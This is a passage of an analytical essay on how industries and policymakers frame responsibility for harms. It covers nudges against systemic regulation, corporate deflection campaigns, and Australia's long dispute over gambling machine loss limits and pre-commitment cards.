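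A company can use the same facts to resist blame and regulation. Petticrew, Katikireddi and colleagues (2017), in *‘Nothing can be done until everything is done’*, collected statements from the alcohol, food, soft drink and gambling industries. Companies often said that a problem had too many causes for anyone to blame one product, and that taxes or restrictions were too simple. Of 37 submissions by international drinks producers to a World Health Organization consultation on alcohol, 20 mentioned the problem's complexity. Yet the remedies companies preferred, such as education, were no more complex than the ones they rejected. The British bookmaker Gala Coral called problem gambling complex but attributed it to a single cause, saying that it "is complex and is about the person not the specific product".

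When two New York teenagers sued McDonald's over their obesity in 2002, the company successfully argued that obesity has many causes and that the teenagers had to rule out the others. That may have been a fair answer about two individuals, but it has little bearing on incidence, because fast food could raise a country's obesity rate even if nobody could prove that it made a particular teenager obese.

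The commercial version puts companies back into the explanation by treating an industry as one of the conditions that people did not choose. Gilmore, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and conceptualising the commercial determinants of health*, the first paper of a series in *The Lancet*, define these determinants as "the systems, practices and pathways through which commercial actors drive health and equity". They describe a "pathological system" that reinforces itself. Companies grow richer by leaving governments and citizens to pay for the harm their products do. Governments and citizens then grow weaker or come to depend on the companies, which makes regulation less likely.

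Gilmore and colleagues cite an estimate that tobacco, alcohol, ultra-processed food and fossil fuels account for 19 million deaths a year, or 34% of all deaths. With higher estimates for some of the products, they reach 33 million, or 58%. The higher total is the sum of four figures, so it may count some deaths twice, such as that of a heavy drinker who also smoked. Neither total shows how many deaths a realistic policy would prevent, since people would still need energy and food. The estimates are a good reason to examine whole industries, but they cannot show that a particular company's product is defective.

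### What each version supports

The costs and times below are rough orders of magnitude for rich countries, and individual programmes vary a great deal.

| Measure | Version | Typical cost | Who pays | Time to results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income support | Social | The payments themselves | Taxpayers | Weeks for hardship, often years for health |
| Housing | Social | Thousands of dollars a year per household for rent support, far more to build | Taxpayers | Months to rehouse a family, years to build |
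| Treatment | Social | Often thousands of dollars a year per patient | Taxpayers, insurers, patients | Weeks or months for a patient, years for new clinics |
| Product taxes | Commercial | Cheap to run, and they raise money | Buyers and companies | Months to a few years |
| Licensing | Commercial | Inspectors and paperwork | Companies, and customers through prices | One to several years |
| Limits on availability | Commercial | Little public spending, but lost sales and tax revenue | Companies, users, the treasury | Months to a few years |
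| Competition policy | Commercial | Millions of dollars for a large case | Taxpayers and companies | Often five years or more |

Income support looks like poor value if its only purpose is to reduce harm from gambling machines. Giving $1,000 a year to each of the 100,000 people in the example would cost $100 million. If it prevented 119 cases of gambling harm, that would be about $840,000 per case. But Link and Phelan argue that policymakers should count a measure's effects on every disease, and extra income might also reduce depression or heart disease.

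Taxes can change products quickly. Britain announced a levy on sugary soft drinks in 2016, and by February 2019, 33.8% fewer drinks contained enough sugar to incur it, according to *Parliamentary reaction to the announcement and implementation*. This is evidence about recipes and doesn't show whether the levy affected obesity.

Competition policy could make harms worse if companies design harmful features because they are competing for the heaviest users, since splitting one company into three may intensify that competition. It is more promising where the harm comes from a dominant company's political influence, or where customers would leave for a safer product if they could.

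### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly complain that some structural accounts are unfalsifiable. If someone responds to every successful product fix by predicting that the harm will return in another form, but never says when or how much, no evidence could count against the claim. Phelan and colleagues see a similar danger in their own theory, because when well-off people behave unhealthily, its defenders can always say afterwards that they valued status over health.

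The theory does predict that money and knowledge should help less against diseases that nobody knows how to prevent or treat. Phelan and colleagues report that socioeconomic gaps in mortality were indeed wider for lung cancer and ischaemic heart disease, which are highly preventable, than for brain cancer. The theory also implies wider gaps for deaths that health care can avert than for deaths overall, but *Socio-economic inequalities in rates of amenable mortality in Scotland* found no significant difference. People who make structural claims about a product could make similarly testable predictions by naming the substitute they expect, the size of the effect and a date.

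Nothing in the theory requires governments to delay cheap fixes, though another complaint is that structural arguments do delay them. If slower machines would prevent 119 cases a year, waiting ten years for the local economy to recover first would allow 1,190 preventable cases. But Phelan and colleagues themselves recommend air bags, window guards in high-rise flats and the removal of lead paint, because these protect people regardless of how much money or knowledge they have. A loss limit built into every gambling machine would protect gamblers in the same way.

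The hardest objection to answer is that structural explanations leave nobody accountable, since nobody can sue "society". Part of the reply is that people often created the conditions. Ross (2023), in *What is social structural explanation?*, discusses Haslanger's example of Jason, a poor factory worker who loses his job after the city cancels the only bus that gets him to work by six in the morning. If the bus had been running and he had ignored it, his own choice would explain the loss. Instead, a budget cut explains it, and voters can hold the city government responsible for that cut.

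Competition between companies is a harder case, because no single official decided on it. But a company that says it cannot afford to make its product safer unless its rivals do too should welcome a rule that binds them all. If it lobbies against that rule, competition is a weak excuse for not making the product safer.

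## Blaming the user, and the argument that small remedies displace large ones

A company that lobbies against a binding rule may offer something milder in its place, such as a helpline, a leaflet or an app for tracking one's own habits. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2023), the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argue that a small remedy can leave the public worse off, even if it helps a few people, if it makes a larger one less likely. They had spent about two decades designing small remedies themselves. In their reply to critics, *Where next for behavioral public policy?*, they recall that some of these failed outright and others had very little effect compared with the size of the problem.

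A policy in the i-frame (for "individual") leaves the rules alone and tries to change what people do within them. A policy in the s-frame (for "system") changes the rules, for example through laws or taxes. Calorie labels are an i-frame policy against obesity, and a sugar tax is an s-frame one. Many i-frame policies are "nudges", which steer people towards a choice without removing any option. Enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out is a nudge.

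The journal printed dozens of commentaries with the article, including one in which Hallsworth objected that the distinction between i-frame and s-frame is weak when examined closely. Chater and Loewenstein answered that a policy's classification depends on whose choices are in question. A ban on cigarette displays is i-frame for smokers, who can still buy cigarettes, and s-frame for shopkeepers, who have to obey it.

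The i-frame matches the user framing fairly closely. The s-frame is broader than the structural framing because it includes rules about product design as well as social programmes. If small remedies displace large ones, people who want slower gambling machines should be as worried as people who want to rebuild the town's economy.

### The argument and its break-even point

The argument runs as follows:

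1. Remedies aimed at individuals usually have modest effects.
2. Systemic measures could do much more.
3. Companies that would lose from systemic measures promote individual remedies.
4. Attention to individual remedies lowers support for systemic measures.
5. Individual remedies can therefore do more harm than good.

The conclusion would follow even if no company had ever promoted anything. Corporate promotion matters as a clue, because a company would have little reason to pay for a campaign that it expected to speed up regulation. (It might just be buying goodwill, though.)

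Whether a small remedy does net harm depends on how much harm it prevents and how much it reduces the chance of a larger remedy. Suppose a helpline would prevent 5 cases of gambling harm a year, and a speed limit on all machines would prevent 100. The helpline does net harm if it lowers the speed limit's chance of passing by more than 5 percentage points. If it prevented 40 cases, it would have to lower that chance by more than 40 points, which is a large drop. And if the speed limit had only a 2% chance of passing, even a helpline that prevented 5 cases could not do net harm, because the speed limit would prevent only 2 cases a year in expectation.

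### How much individual remedies achieve

Some of the best evidence comes from "nudge units", government teams that test such policies on the public. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) analysed all 126 randomized trials that two large American units had run, covering 23 million people. The average nudge increased the behaviour it targeted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for nudges in academic journals, as Chater and Loewenstein report. Journals prefer striking results, so trials that find small effects often go unpublished, which inflates the published average. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap to this publication bias.

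Saccardo and colleagues (2022) examined 111 nudge trials with 22 million participants, plus two large trials on COVID-19 vaccination. They found that nudges looked more effective when researchers measured a narrow outcome over a short period.

Researchers dispute how far to correct for publication bias. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies. The interventions included information, appeals and comparisons with neighbours as well as nudges. Before correction, a randomly chosen person who received an intervention had a 54% chance of behaving more greenly than the average person who had not, where 50% would mean no effect. Another team had calculated 58% from the same data. After correction, the average effect was zero, and the data were 63.5 times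 as probable if there was no average effect as if there was one.

That result depends heavily on how the correction works. Small studies often report larger effects than big ones, and the main model treats this as a sign of missing studies. But small projects could also have larger effects because they can give each household more attention. When Hardaker and colleagues left out the models that rely on this pattern, the data favoured neither answer. Even after the full correction, the 11 estimates for nudges in the narrow sense slightly favoured a real effect. A very small benefit is hard to rule out, since a trial would need about 40,000 people to detect an effect as small as the largest studies reported.

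Some nudges change behaviour a great deal. In Switzerland, more than 85% of individual customers whose supplier put them on a more expensive green electricity tariff stayed on it for years. In his commentary, the economist Richard Thaler, who wrote *Nudge* (2008) with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, cites Britain's NEST pension scheme, which enrols workers automatically and which only about 8% opt out of.

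Chater and Loewenstein doubt that either nudge solved much. The Swiss default mostly reassigned green electricity that already existed, so it did not directly change how much of the country's power was green. In Britain, the important change was a law that required employers to provide pensions. This criticism seems right to me about the tariff but a little harsh about the pensions, because the opt-out may have helped to get the law passed.

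So the first premise is true on average, with exceptions. The second is true of some systemic measures. For example, after San Jose, California, banned plastic bags, the number of bags found in its storm drains fell by 89%. But Chater and Loewenstein accept that many systemic policies fail and that some backfire.

### BP's carbon footprint and Keep America Beautiful

In the early 2000s the oil company BP began a large advertising campaign under the slogan "Beyond Petroleum". It promoted the idea of a personal "carbon footprint", the emissions caused by a person's way of life, and offered an online calculator that nearly 300,000 people used in 2004. One advertisement told people to go on a low-carbon diet. Campaigners, media organizations and government agencies then built their own calculators.

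The climate scientist Michael Mann, whose account Chater and Loewenstein follow, argues that BP and its allies first disputed climate science, then began emphasizing personal responsibility when that position became hard to defend. The campaign is well documented, but Mann infers its purpose from the order of events. A marketing department that sincerely wanted to help people save energy could have produced the same calculator.

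Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter campaign from the 1950s, has a clearer link to industry. Drinks and packaging companies, including the American Can Company and later Coca-Cola, conceived and funded it. In its best-known advertisement, an actor in Native American dress paddles a canoe through increasingly dirty water and walks to a motorway, where a passenger throws a paper bag out of a car. The closing line was "People start pollution. People can stop it." An advertisement about the number of disposable containers would have drawn attention to the sponsors.

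Food, drink and packaging companies meanwhile lobbied against bans and taxes on plastic. By the time Chater and Loewenstein wrote, two American states had banned plastic bags and ten had passed laws stopping their towns from doing so. The companies that funded the litter campaign did not necessarily lobby for each of these laws, so the link between the two activities is clearer for the industry as a whole than for any one firm.

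Similar disputes surround the Reno Model of responsible gambling, Purdue's statements about people who abused its drug, and parental controls on social media.

### Whether people drop the larger remedy

Thaler remarked in 2017 that critics who warned of small remedies displacing large ones could point to little more than a newspaper opinion piece that Loewenstein had co-written. David Hagmann and Emily Ho read his remark and worked with Loewenstein to design a test of the claim, as the three recount in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*. They published six experiments in 2019.

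The first study had 201 participants, recruited online. They read about a nudge that would put households on renewable electricity unless they opted out, and about a tax of $40 per ton of carbon emissions, then imagined being policymakers. Half could adopt the tax or do nothing, and 70% of them adopted the tax. The other half could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55% of them adopted the tax.

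Later experiments varied the participants, the policies and the order of the questions. The table gives the percentage who supported the carbon tax.

| Experiment | Tax offered alone or first | Nudge offered with it or first |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat, costs of the tax not emphasized | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, costs of the tax emphasized | 46% | 38% |
| Green energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
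| Unrelated pension nudge | 44% | 44% |
| Graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| Final experiment, no extra information | 70% | 60% |
| Final experiment, nudge's small effect explained | 70% | 72% |

The falls in the two repeats and the final experiment were not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the pooled result is much stronger. The pension nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people were not just reluctant to adopt two policies at once. But when people considered a pension nudge first, support for higher social security contributions fell from 59% to 41%.

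Participants generally rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax, although it is far less effective. In the final experiment, explaining how little the nudge would cut emissions removed the displacement. Pointing out that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes also removed it, and raised support for the carbon tax to 73%. Neither explanation significantly changed support for the nudge. Displacement therefore seems to depend on the hope that a painless measure will be enough, and a government could offer a helpline with less risk if it was honest about how few people the helpline would save.

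However, these decisions were hypothetical. A 15-point fall in a survey does not mean that a tax is 15 points less likely to become law, and the break-even calculation depends on the change in that likelihood.

Other evidence is mixed. Chater and Loewenstein cite an experiment by Werfel (2017), in which Japanese households that had to report their energy-saving actions became less supportive of a carbon tax, and a meta-analysis by Maki and colleagues (2019), which found that green behaviour slightly reduced support for environmental policy. In two newer studies by Hagmann, Chater, Loewenstein and a colleague, people who read about individual solutions were more likely to hold individuals responsible for a problem. But Sparkman and colleagues (2021) concluded that a focus on personal behaviour rarely hinders support for climate policy and can boost it, and Ghasemi and colleagues (2025) found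 no loss of support for systemic solutions in Australia or Iran.

Small remedies can displace large ones, but nobody has shown that they usually do. Chater and Loewenstein propose that one mechanism is the belief that there is a fixed amount of responsibility, so that assigning more to the individual leaves less for the system. That belief is mistaken, because causal shares need not add up to 100%, but voters who hold it may still act on it.

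### Complements, and measures nobody will pass

Many critics replied that the two kinds of remedy belong together. Zhao and Chen (2023) argue that individual measures can increase support for systemic ones, and that systemic ones can fail without them. American governments, for example, combined cigarette warning labels with taxes and bans on indoor smoking, and the smoking rate fell from around 50% in the mid-twentieth century to below 15%.

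Chater and Loewenstein agree that small and large remedies can complement each other, and regret not having said so more clearly. They worry that politicians will use the small ones to avoid the large ones. Shortly before he became Britain's prime minister and set up the first nudge unit, David Cameron said in a talk that behavioural economics could achieve what government "bullying" and "badgering" could not. Researchers' time is also limited, and those who spend a year on letters to taxpayers can't spend it on tax law.

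Sunstein was less conciliatory. He wrote that he had never seen displacement in his own government work, and he dismissed the survey experiments as "unreliable non-evidence". He also thought that behavioural scientists' enthusiasm for nudges would not make a list of 100 reasons why system reform had failed in areas such as climate change. Chater and Loewenstein replied that other senior officials had told them of cases, and that they had never called nudges a major cause of the failure. These recollections settle little, but Sunstein's point about why reform failed is stronger, because if nudges have only a tiny effect on legislation, even a weak one may be worth having.

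Sunstein also called their account of corporate influence a conspiracy theory. This is unfair, since companies can adopt the same tactic separately and in public, each for its own profit.

The most practical objection is that the large remedy may not be available. Thaler and Sunstein wrote in *Nudge* that getting prices right was the most important step for the environment. But in a passage quoted in *Low taxes and informative nudges in the control of negative externalities*, they recommended nudges in the meantime because higher prices are politically difficult. Thaler wrote in his commentary that governments make mistakes, and that a right to opt out protects people from them. Two other commentators, Johnson and Dana, warned that a bad regulation can do far more damage than a bad nudge.

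The break-even calculation supports Thaler and Sunstein where a systemic measure has almost no chance of being adopted. But that chance can change, and Chater and Loewenstein want researchers to work on improving it. They argue that experts often know roughly what would help and that the main obstacle is organized opposition from those who would lose money.

In 2025 they and their co-authors turned this into a research agenda. They want behavioural scientists to help design systemic policies, introduce them, explain them to the public, and study how popular movements bring about change. They cite a laboratory traffic game in which players at first opposed a congestion charge but came to support it after experiencing its benefits. A survey taken before a law passes may therefore underestimate eventual support for it.

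Researchers who follow the agenda would also rely less on randomized trials. A government can randomly assign taxpayers to receive different letters, but it can hardly impose a carbon tax on a random half of the country. If officials require a trial before adopting any policy, they will mostly adopt small ones. The alternatives include historical comparisons and natural experiments, in which an event or rule changes conditions for some people and not others. These methods usually provide less certain evidence about cause, so researchers will have to accept more doubt about whether a policy worked.

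### When to call it deflection

Deflection occurs when someone proposes a strong measure, someone else shifts responsibility to users, and a weaker measure replaces the strong one. It would occur if, for example, a legislator proposed a loss limit for every gambling machine, the industry replied that the trouble lies with a few compulsive gamblers, and the legislature funded a helpline instead. A helpline that passes alongside the loss limit is not deflection, and neither is a campaign for personal responsibility when nobody has proposed anything stronger. To show that the industry's argument made the difference, a historian would also need evidence that the limit could otherwise have passed, such as legislators who gave the argument as their reason for changing sides.

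The industry may believe what it says. In another commentary, Thomas, Kay and Laurin argue that people who see a moral wrong automatically look for an individual who intended it, and that a system is a poor target for outrage. Many people who earn nothing from gambling think gamblers should control themselves. Chater and Loewenstein add that executives work under rules that virtually require them to promote their companies' interests, whatever they privately think.

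Private documents are the best evidence of a deliberate strategy. The broadcaster NPR found papers from the 1970s that, according to Chater and Loewenstein, confirm the plastics industry knew large-scale recycling would never pay. The industry kept promoting it anyway. These papers are stronger evidence than anything in the story of BP's calculator.

A company's treatment of the individual remedies it claims to favour is a better test of its sincerity than its lobbying against a rule, because a sincere believer in personal responsibility would oppose the rule too. British gambling companies agreed to display the odds of winning on slot machines, but made them difficult to find, read or understand, according to Chater and Loewenstein. A company that wanted its customers to make informed choices would have displayed the odds clearly. It would also drop a remedy that trials had shown to be useless,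 and keep one that worked even if sales fell.

Proof of bad faith would still not show that the user framing was wrong. BP's motives do not affect how much households could cut their emissions.

Companies can also deflect with a structural framing, as the drinks and gambling companies in Petticrew and colleagues' study did by citing a problem's many causes. Systemic measures can also protect an industry. The ten state laws against local bag bans belong to the s-frame as much as the bans do, because they also changed the rules. Economists call it "regulatory capture" when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

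A structural explanation also implies a remedy, so legislators can test whether whoever offers the explanation would support that remedy. If a manufacturer blames gambling losses on unemployment, legislators can ask how much tax it would pay to create jobs.

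## Gambling machines and the dispute over problem gamblers

Companies that make or run gambling machines usually blame their customers' losses on a minority of "problem gamblers", and seldom on unemployment. Australians have debated that claim in unusual detail because most states let the machines spread through pubs and clubs in the 1990s. The fullest account is the Productivity Commission's *Gambling* (2010), an inquiry by the federal government's independent advisory body on economic and social policy. It found that people who only buy lottery tickets run little risk of serious problems, and that the risk rises steeply the more often people play the machines.

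### What happens when someone presses the button

Each time a player presses the button, a random number generator determines where the reels on the screen will stop. The result does not depend on earlier ones, so a machine that has paid nothing all evening is no more likely to pay on the next spin. The odds and prize for each combination of symbols determine the "return to player", the share of stakes the machine pays back over many thousands of games. The Australian average is about 90%.

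Someone who brings $100 can expect to go home with $90 only if they stake each dollar once. Most people bet their winnings again, and the machine keeps an average of 10% each time. A player who stakes the whole $100, then keeps staking whatever comes back, can expect to have $90 after one round, $48 after seven and $10 after 22.

The average cost of an hour's play is the stake times the number of spins times the share the machine keeps. At $10 a spin and one spin every three seconds, that is $10 × 1,200 × 10%, or $1,200. A $1 limit per spin cuts it to $120. The Productivity Commission also calculated the cost at a slower pace, taken from an industry-commissioned report, that allows for pauses and free games.

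| Stake per spin | Average hourly loss, a spin every 3 seconds | Average hourly loss, a spin every 5.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1,200 | $654 |
| $5 | $600 | $327 |
| $1 | $120 | $65 |

The Gaming Technologies Association, which represents manufacturers, called the $1,200 figure "patently wrong" as a measure of the actual cost of play, which it put below $11 an hour. But the $11 figure averages revenue across all machines over an assumed 15-hour day, so it doesn't measure how much one person can lose by playing intensively. One gambler lost $16,285 in about ten and a half hours, according to loyalty card records from a club in New South Wales.

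Because results vary with luck, players can take a long time to notice how much they lose on average. In the Commission's simulation of a real game at $10 a spin, 30% of players were ahead after one hour, 7% after 16 hours and about 1% after 64 hours. Someone who remembers many winning evenings may think they roughly break even over a year, but they will almost certainly be wrong.

Two other features may add to the confusion. Modern machines let people bet on many lines at once. If a player stakes five cents on each of 20 lines and one line pays 30 cents, the player has lost 70 cents, but the machine flashes its lights and plays music as it would for a win. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win. The second feature is the near miss, a losing spin that looks close to a winning one, which designers can make common. Suppose the jackpot symbol fills six of the 30 positions on each of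 the first two reels and one of the 30 on the third. The player will see two jackpot symbols and a miss about once every 26 spins, and the jackpot about once every 750.

The laboratory evidence is stronger for disguised losses than for near misses. Dixon and colleagues (2010) found that disguised losses made players sweat, a sign of arousal, about as much as real wins did. Clark and colleagues (2009) found that near misses activated some of the same brain regions as wins. But Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2020) reviewed the research, ran their own experiments, and found little support for the old belief that near misses keep people playing. None of these experiments followed players long enough to show whether either feature causes addiction.

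### The Reno Model

The best-known statement of the user framing is a 2004 paper by the psychologists Alex Blaszczynski, Robert Ladouceur and Howard Shaffer, known in the field as the Reno Model. It starts from the idea that the decision to gamble belongs to the individual, who needs accurate information to make it. On this view, most people gamble without harm and a minority get into trouble, so governments, companies, researchers and clinicians should cooperate to inform gamblers, help those in difficulty, and test measures scientifically before relying on them.

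This view has considerable merit. About 70% of Australians gambled in the year before the Productivity Commission reported, and a restriction on everyone also limits people who were doing no harm. Some restrictions also do little to protect gamblers. The Commission concluded that most states shut their gaming rooms at hours when hardly anyone was playing. The three researchers who proposed the model have since argued that it is compatible with a public health approach.

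Critics dispute the model's starting point. *Gamblers' perceptions of responsibility for gambling harm* (Marko, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) cites the psychologist Jim Orford's objection that a focus on responsible gambling makes the products look basically unproblematic and the harm look exceptional. The demand for evidence has also been uneven, because governments introduced the machines without the kind of study that companies now want before anyone restricts them.

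Marko and colleagues asked 363 regular gamblers in New South Wales and Victoria what caused gambling harm and how to prevent it. They deliberately did not mention responsibility, but most respondents wrote about it. Respondents said gamblers should "know when to stop" and "set limits", much the same language as official campaigns, which have told people that "you've got the power". This fits the critics' suspicion that the slogans lead gamblers to blame themselves, but the slogans may equally reflect what people already thought.

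Some of the best evidence for changing the machines came from a 2001 study led by Blaszczynski, the Reno Model's first author, and paid for by the industry. The study put modified machines into real venues. Slower reels made the game duller for everyone without clearly helping problem gamblers. With a $1 maximum bet, people played for a shorter time, made fewer bets and lost less, and few noticed the change. The manufacturers' association told the Commission that this was the only research on machines in use since 1999 that it trusted.

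The study's weakness was that some players could have moved to an unmodified machine nearby. It also left unclear how many people a $1 limit would help. Only 7.5% of its problem gamblers usually bet more than $1 a spin, compared with 2.3% of other players, but a later Queensland survey estimated that half of problem gamblers spent $1 or more, compared with 12% of recreational gamblers.

### Addiction by design

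The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years in Las Vegas interviewing heavy players and the people who designed their machines. In *Addiction by Design* (2012) she describes a state that players called "the zone", in which they lost awareness of time, money and other people. Many told her they did not play to win, and that a win mattered because it let them keep playing. Designers worked to lengthen what they called "time on device" with faster play, comfortable seats and fewer reasons to stop.

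Schüll locates addiction in the interaction between a person and a machine, and does not claim that the machine would addict anyone who played it. Her book therefore fits the case in which a harm needs two causes at once. Interviews with heavy players cannot show how many of them would have been harmed by something else. But the designers told her what they were trying to do, which makes it harder to believe that the design is incidental.

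Charles Livingstone, a public health researcher at Monash University, has been the most persistent advocate of the product framing in Australia. In 2007, he and Richard Woolley argued that talk of a few troubled individuals protects the machines' design from scrutiny, along with a business that depends on those individuals' losses.

*Three Contrasting Accounts of Electronic Gambling Machine Related Harm* (Myles, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the explanation people read affects whom they hold responsible. It randomly assigned 906 Australians to read about the brain science of addiction, to read about disguised losses and deliberate design, to read a press release from an invented gambling lobby, or to read nothing. Of those who read about design, 88% held the machines' designers responsible for harm, compared with 77% of those who read nothing. In the same two groups, 93% and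 89% held the individual gambler responsible. Chater and Loewenstein suspect that people treat responsibility as a fixed quantity to share out, but here the readers of the design account were more likely to hold designers responsible and no less likely to hold gamblers responsible.

### Where the money comes from

When the Productivity Commission reported, about 600,000 Australians, or 4% of adults, played gambling machines at least weekly. About 95,000 of them, well under 1% of adults, were problem gamblers, and they accounted for around 40% of the money lost on the machines, though the surveys behind this estimate vary.

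Problem gamblers' 40% share of machine losses doesn't establish who is at fault. Losing more than one can afford is part of what makes someone a problem gambler, so the group was bound to include many of the biggest losers. The figure does show how much money is at stake for each side. The Commission wrote that any effective measure will inevitably reduce the industry's revenue. If a loss limit halved what problem gamblers lose, the machines would take in 20% less.

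People who are not problem gamblers also suffer harm. Marko and colleagues cite a survey in the state of Victoria in which people outside the high-risk category reported 70% of the harms. Geoffrey Rose based his case for population-wide measures on the same pattern.

The industry has used percentages of the whole population to make the opposite point. It multiplied the 7.5% of problem gamblers who usually bet more than $1 by the estimated 2.1% of adults who have gambling problems, and concluded that a $1 limit "may" help 0.16% of adults. The arithmetic is correct, but most adults never use the machines, so the percentage would be small even if the limit helped everyone who needed it.

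### Slogans, exclusion and limits that players set themselves

Researchers have tested several remedies that follow from the user framing. One was the British gambling industry's main slogan, "When the fun stops, stop". Newall and colleagues (2022) had people bet real money online with or without the slogan on the screen, and found no sign that it reduced their betting.

Self-exclusion lets gamblers ask venues or betting companies to turn them away. It helps some people a lot, but they have to sign up and somebody has to recognize them afterwards. In New South Wales, enforcement has largely depended on the staff of each venue, according to Inside State Government's *New gaming reforms to cash in on facial recognition*. A register is easier to enforce online. Australia's national register, BetStop, covers online betting but not gambling machines. It received more than 67,000 registrations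 in its first three years and had more than 41,000 active exclusions in August 2026, according to the Australian Government (2026).

Pre-commitment means setting a loss or time limit before gambling. In a voluntary scheme, a player who reaches the limit set on their card can take the card out and keep playing. The Productivity Commission thought such schemes still did some good, but helped people make resolutions more than commitments. Few gamblers use them. Victoria has required every venue to offer a voluntary system called YourPlay, according to a Parliament of Victoria research paper. An official evaluation in 2019 found that players used it for only about 0.01% of the money they staked in pubs and clubs.

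Persuading more people to set limits may not be enough to reduce their losses. Ivanova and colleagues (2019) prompted randomly selected online slot players in Finland to choose a deposit limit. Many more of these players set limits than in the comparison group, but both groups lost about the same amount. Players may choose limits too high to affect them, or those who most need a limit may avoid setting one.

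The Commission therefore proposed "full" pre-commitment, with a card that would work on every machine in every venue. Each player would start with a safe default limit and could choose a different one or none, but once a player had chosen a limit, the machines would enforce it. The scheme combines the user and product framings because the gambler chooses the limit and the machine must be designed to enforce it.

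It also recommended a $1 maximum bet by 2016 and a rule that players could insert no more than $20 at a time. New South Wales then allowed them to load $10,000.

Companies objected that players would make up for a $1 bet limit by playing longer. The Commission answered that someone who plays for one hour at $10 a spin is unlikely to play for ten hours at $1. It also pointed out that the industry was predicting ruinous losses of revenue, which could not happen if players compensated fully. The objection that the limit would spoil the game has more force. Clubs Australia said the limit would turn gambling machines into "amusement devices", and some recreational players do enjoy an occasional large bet.

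### The Gillard–Wilkie agreement

The proposals gained an unexpected chance of becoming law when the August 2010 election left Julia Gillard's Labor Party without a majority. Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of parliament from Tasmania, made reform of the machines a condition of his support. *The lobby group that got more bang for its buck* (Panichi, 2013) reports that within days the government told Wilkie it would not accept the $1 limit and that pre-commitment was the best it could offer. Livingstone, who sat on the government's expert advisory group, suspected that the clubs had suggested this, though he had no proof. He said that a $1 limit was simple, while pre-commitment had "a hundred moving parts" and so was easier to water down.

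The clubs then also campaigned against pre-commitment. In their first advertisements, they called it un-Australian. In a second campaign, "Won't Work Will Hurt", they sent letters to voters in 18 electorates in New South Wales and every Labor-held seat in Queensland. They also put up billboards on which they named the local member of parliament and asked why they would not stand up for the community. The clubs and their allies spent about $3.5 million. Polls showed between two-thirds and four-fifths of Australians supported reform, but few of these supporters would have changed their vote over it, whereas people who feared their club would close might have.

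In November 2011 Gillard gained another vote in parliament, so she no longer depended on Wilkie. On 21 January 2012 she dropped the national scheme, citing a lack of parliamentary support, and offered a trial in the Australian Capital Territory (ACT). Biggs (2012), writing for the parliamentary library, listed the other measures: electronic warnings, a $250 daily limit on withdrawals from cash machines in venues, 50 more financial counsellors, and a requirement that new gambling machines be able to enforce limits. One campaigner thought the package might go further than the original plan. The government set aside $36 million to compensate and equip the ACT's clubs, and $300,000 for an online counselling service.

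Wilkie withdrew his support for the government, though Macklin (2012), the minister responsible, quoted him as calling the new measures "still worth voting for". The trial never took place. In February 2013 the ACT's clubs voted to wait until after the next election. Labor lost that election, and the new government repealed most of the remaining law in 2014.

A weaker measure replaced a stronger one, but the user framing was only part of the reason. The clubs' most effective argument was about jobs and junior sport, and Gillard's extra vote removed the pressure to keep her promise. The clubs did tell the advisory group that the reforms would not help problem gamblers. Nobody had tested that claim, and the one trial that might have tested it needed the clubs' consent.

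### Three states and three cards

Tasmania came closest to a binding card. In 2022 its government directed the state regulator to build one, and the regulator developed a card with mandatory loss limits for introduction in 2025 (Tasmanian Liquor and Gaming Commission, 2026). In November 2024 the government deferred the card, saying it wanted to reduce harm while leaving people to "exercise their free choice" (Tasmanian Government, 2024). In January 2026 the treasurer announced a replacement package built around facial recognition, to help venues spot people who had excluded themselves. He said venues could also install cash machines with facial recognition and a daily withdrawal limit (Tasmanian Times, 2026).

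By then the government had received a report on the card from the consultants Deloitte. Deloitte estimated that the card would add about $230 million to the state's economy and more than 200 jobs, according to *Pokies Player Card vs Government's New Measures* (2026), a briefing from the office of Meg Webb, a member of the state's upper house who supported the card. Venues with machines would lose income, but people would spend the money at other businesses that employ more staff. Deloitte also warned that cashless play without mandatory limits could make people spend more, according to SoloAzar's *Tasmania introduces new gambling harm measures as cashless card reform is abandoned*. The government formally cancelled the card in June 2026.

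Victoria has a mandatory system only at Melbourne's Crown casino, where anyone who plays the machines has had to use a YourPlay card with limits since 14 December 2023, according to *Setting limits with YourPlay*, a page by the state regulator, VGCCC. The Premier of Victoria's *New Trial To Help Prevent Gambling Harm* (2025) promised to try mandatory cards in 43 pubs and clubs from September to November 2025. A month later, a member of parliament asked the minister about reports that players would need a card but could decline to set a limit (Parliament of Victoria, *Poker machines*, 2025). Mojo News' *Australians are the world's biggest gamblers* later reported that the government had postponed the trial without setting a new date.

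New South Wales ran a voluntary trial of cashless play from March to September 2024. The chair of the panel in charge said players resisted accounts because they feared that banks and the government would watch their gambling, according to AAP's *Pokies panel pushes to keep cash for gamblers*. The trade magazine Club Management reports that the panel's executive nonetheless recommended mandatory accounts statewide by 2028, with default limits that players could exceed. The hotels' association objected in Liquor & Gaming NSW's *Panel feedback on draft recommendations* that nobody had studied how a mandatory system would affect harm.

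The association was right about the gap in the evidence, because a voluntary trial mostly shows who volunteers. But only a mandatory trial could fill that gap, and the mandatory trials planned for the ACT in 2012 and Victoria in 2025 both stalled.

In August 2026 the New South Wales government chose voluntary accounts, with no date for deciding whether to go further. News Of The Area's *Gambling reforms welcomed but fall short* (2026) reports that the maximum bet will stay at $10, and that older machines will still accept $5,000 at a time. The state will get a single exclusion register with compulsory facial recognition, which social service groups had wanted for years. The latest attempt at a binding limit is a bill introduced in the ACT in October 2026. It would require every player to have a verified account and set a loss limit, and would ban cash machines in venues, according to Tupikova's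 *ACT Bill Would Make Pokies Cashless and Ban ATMs at Venues* (2026).

### Norway takes the machines away

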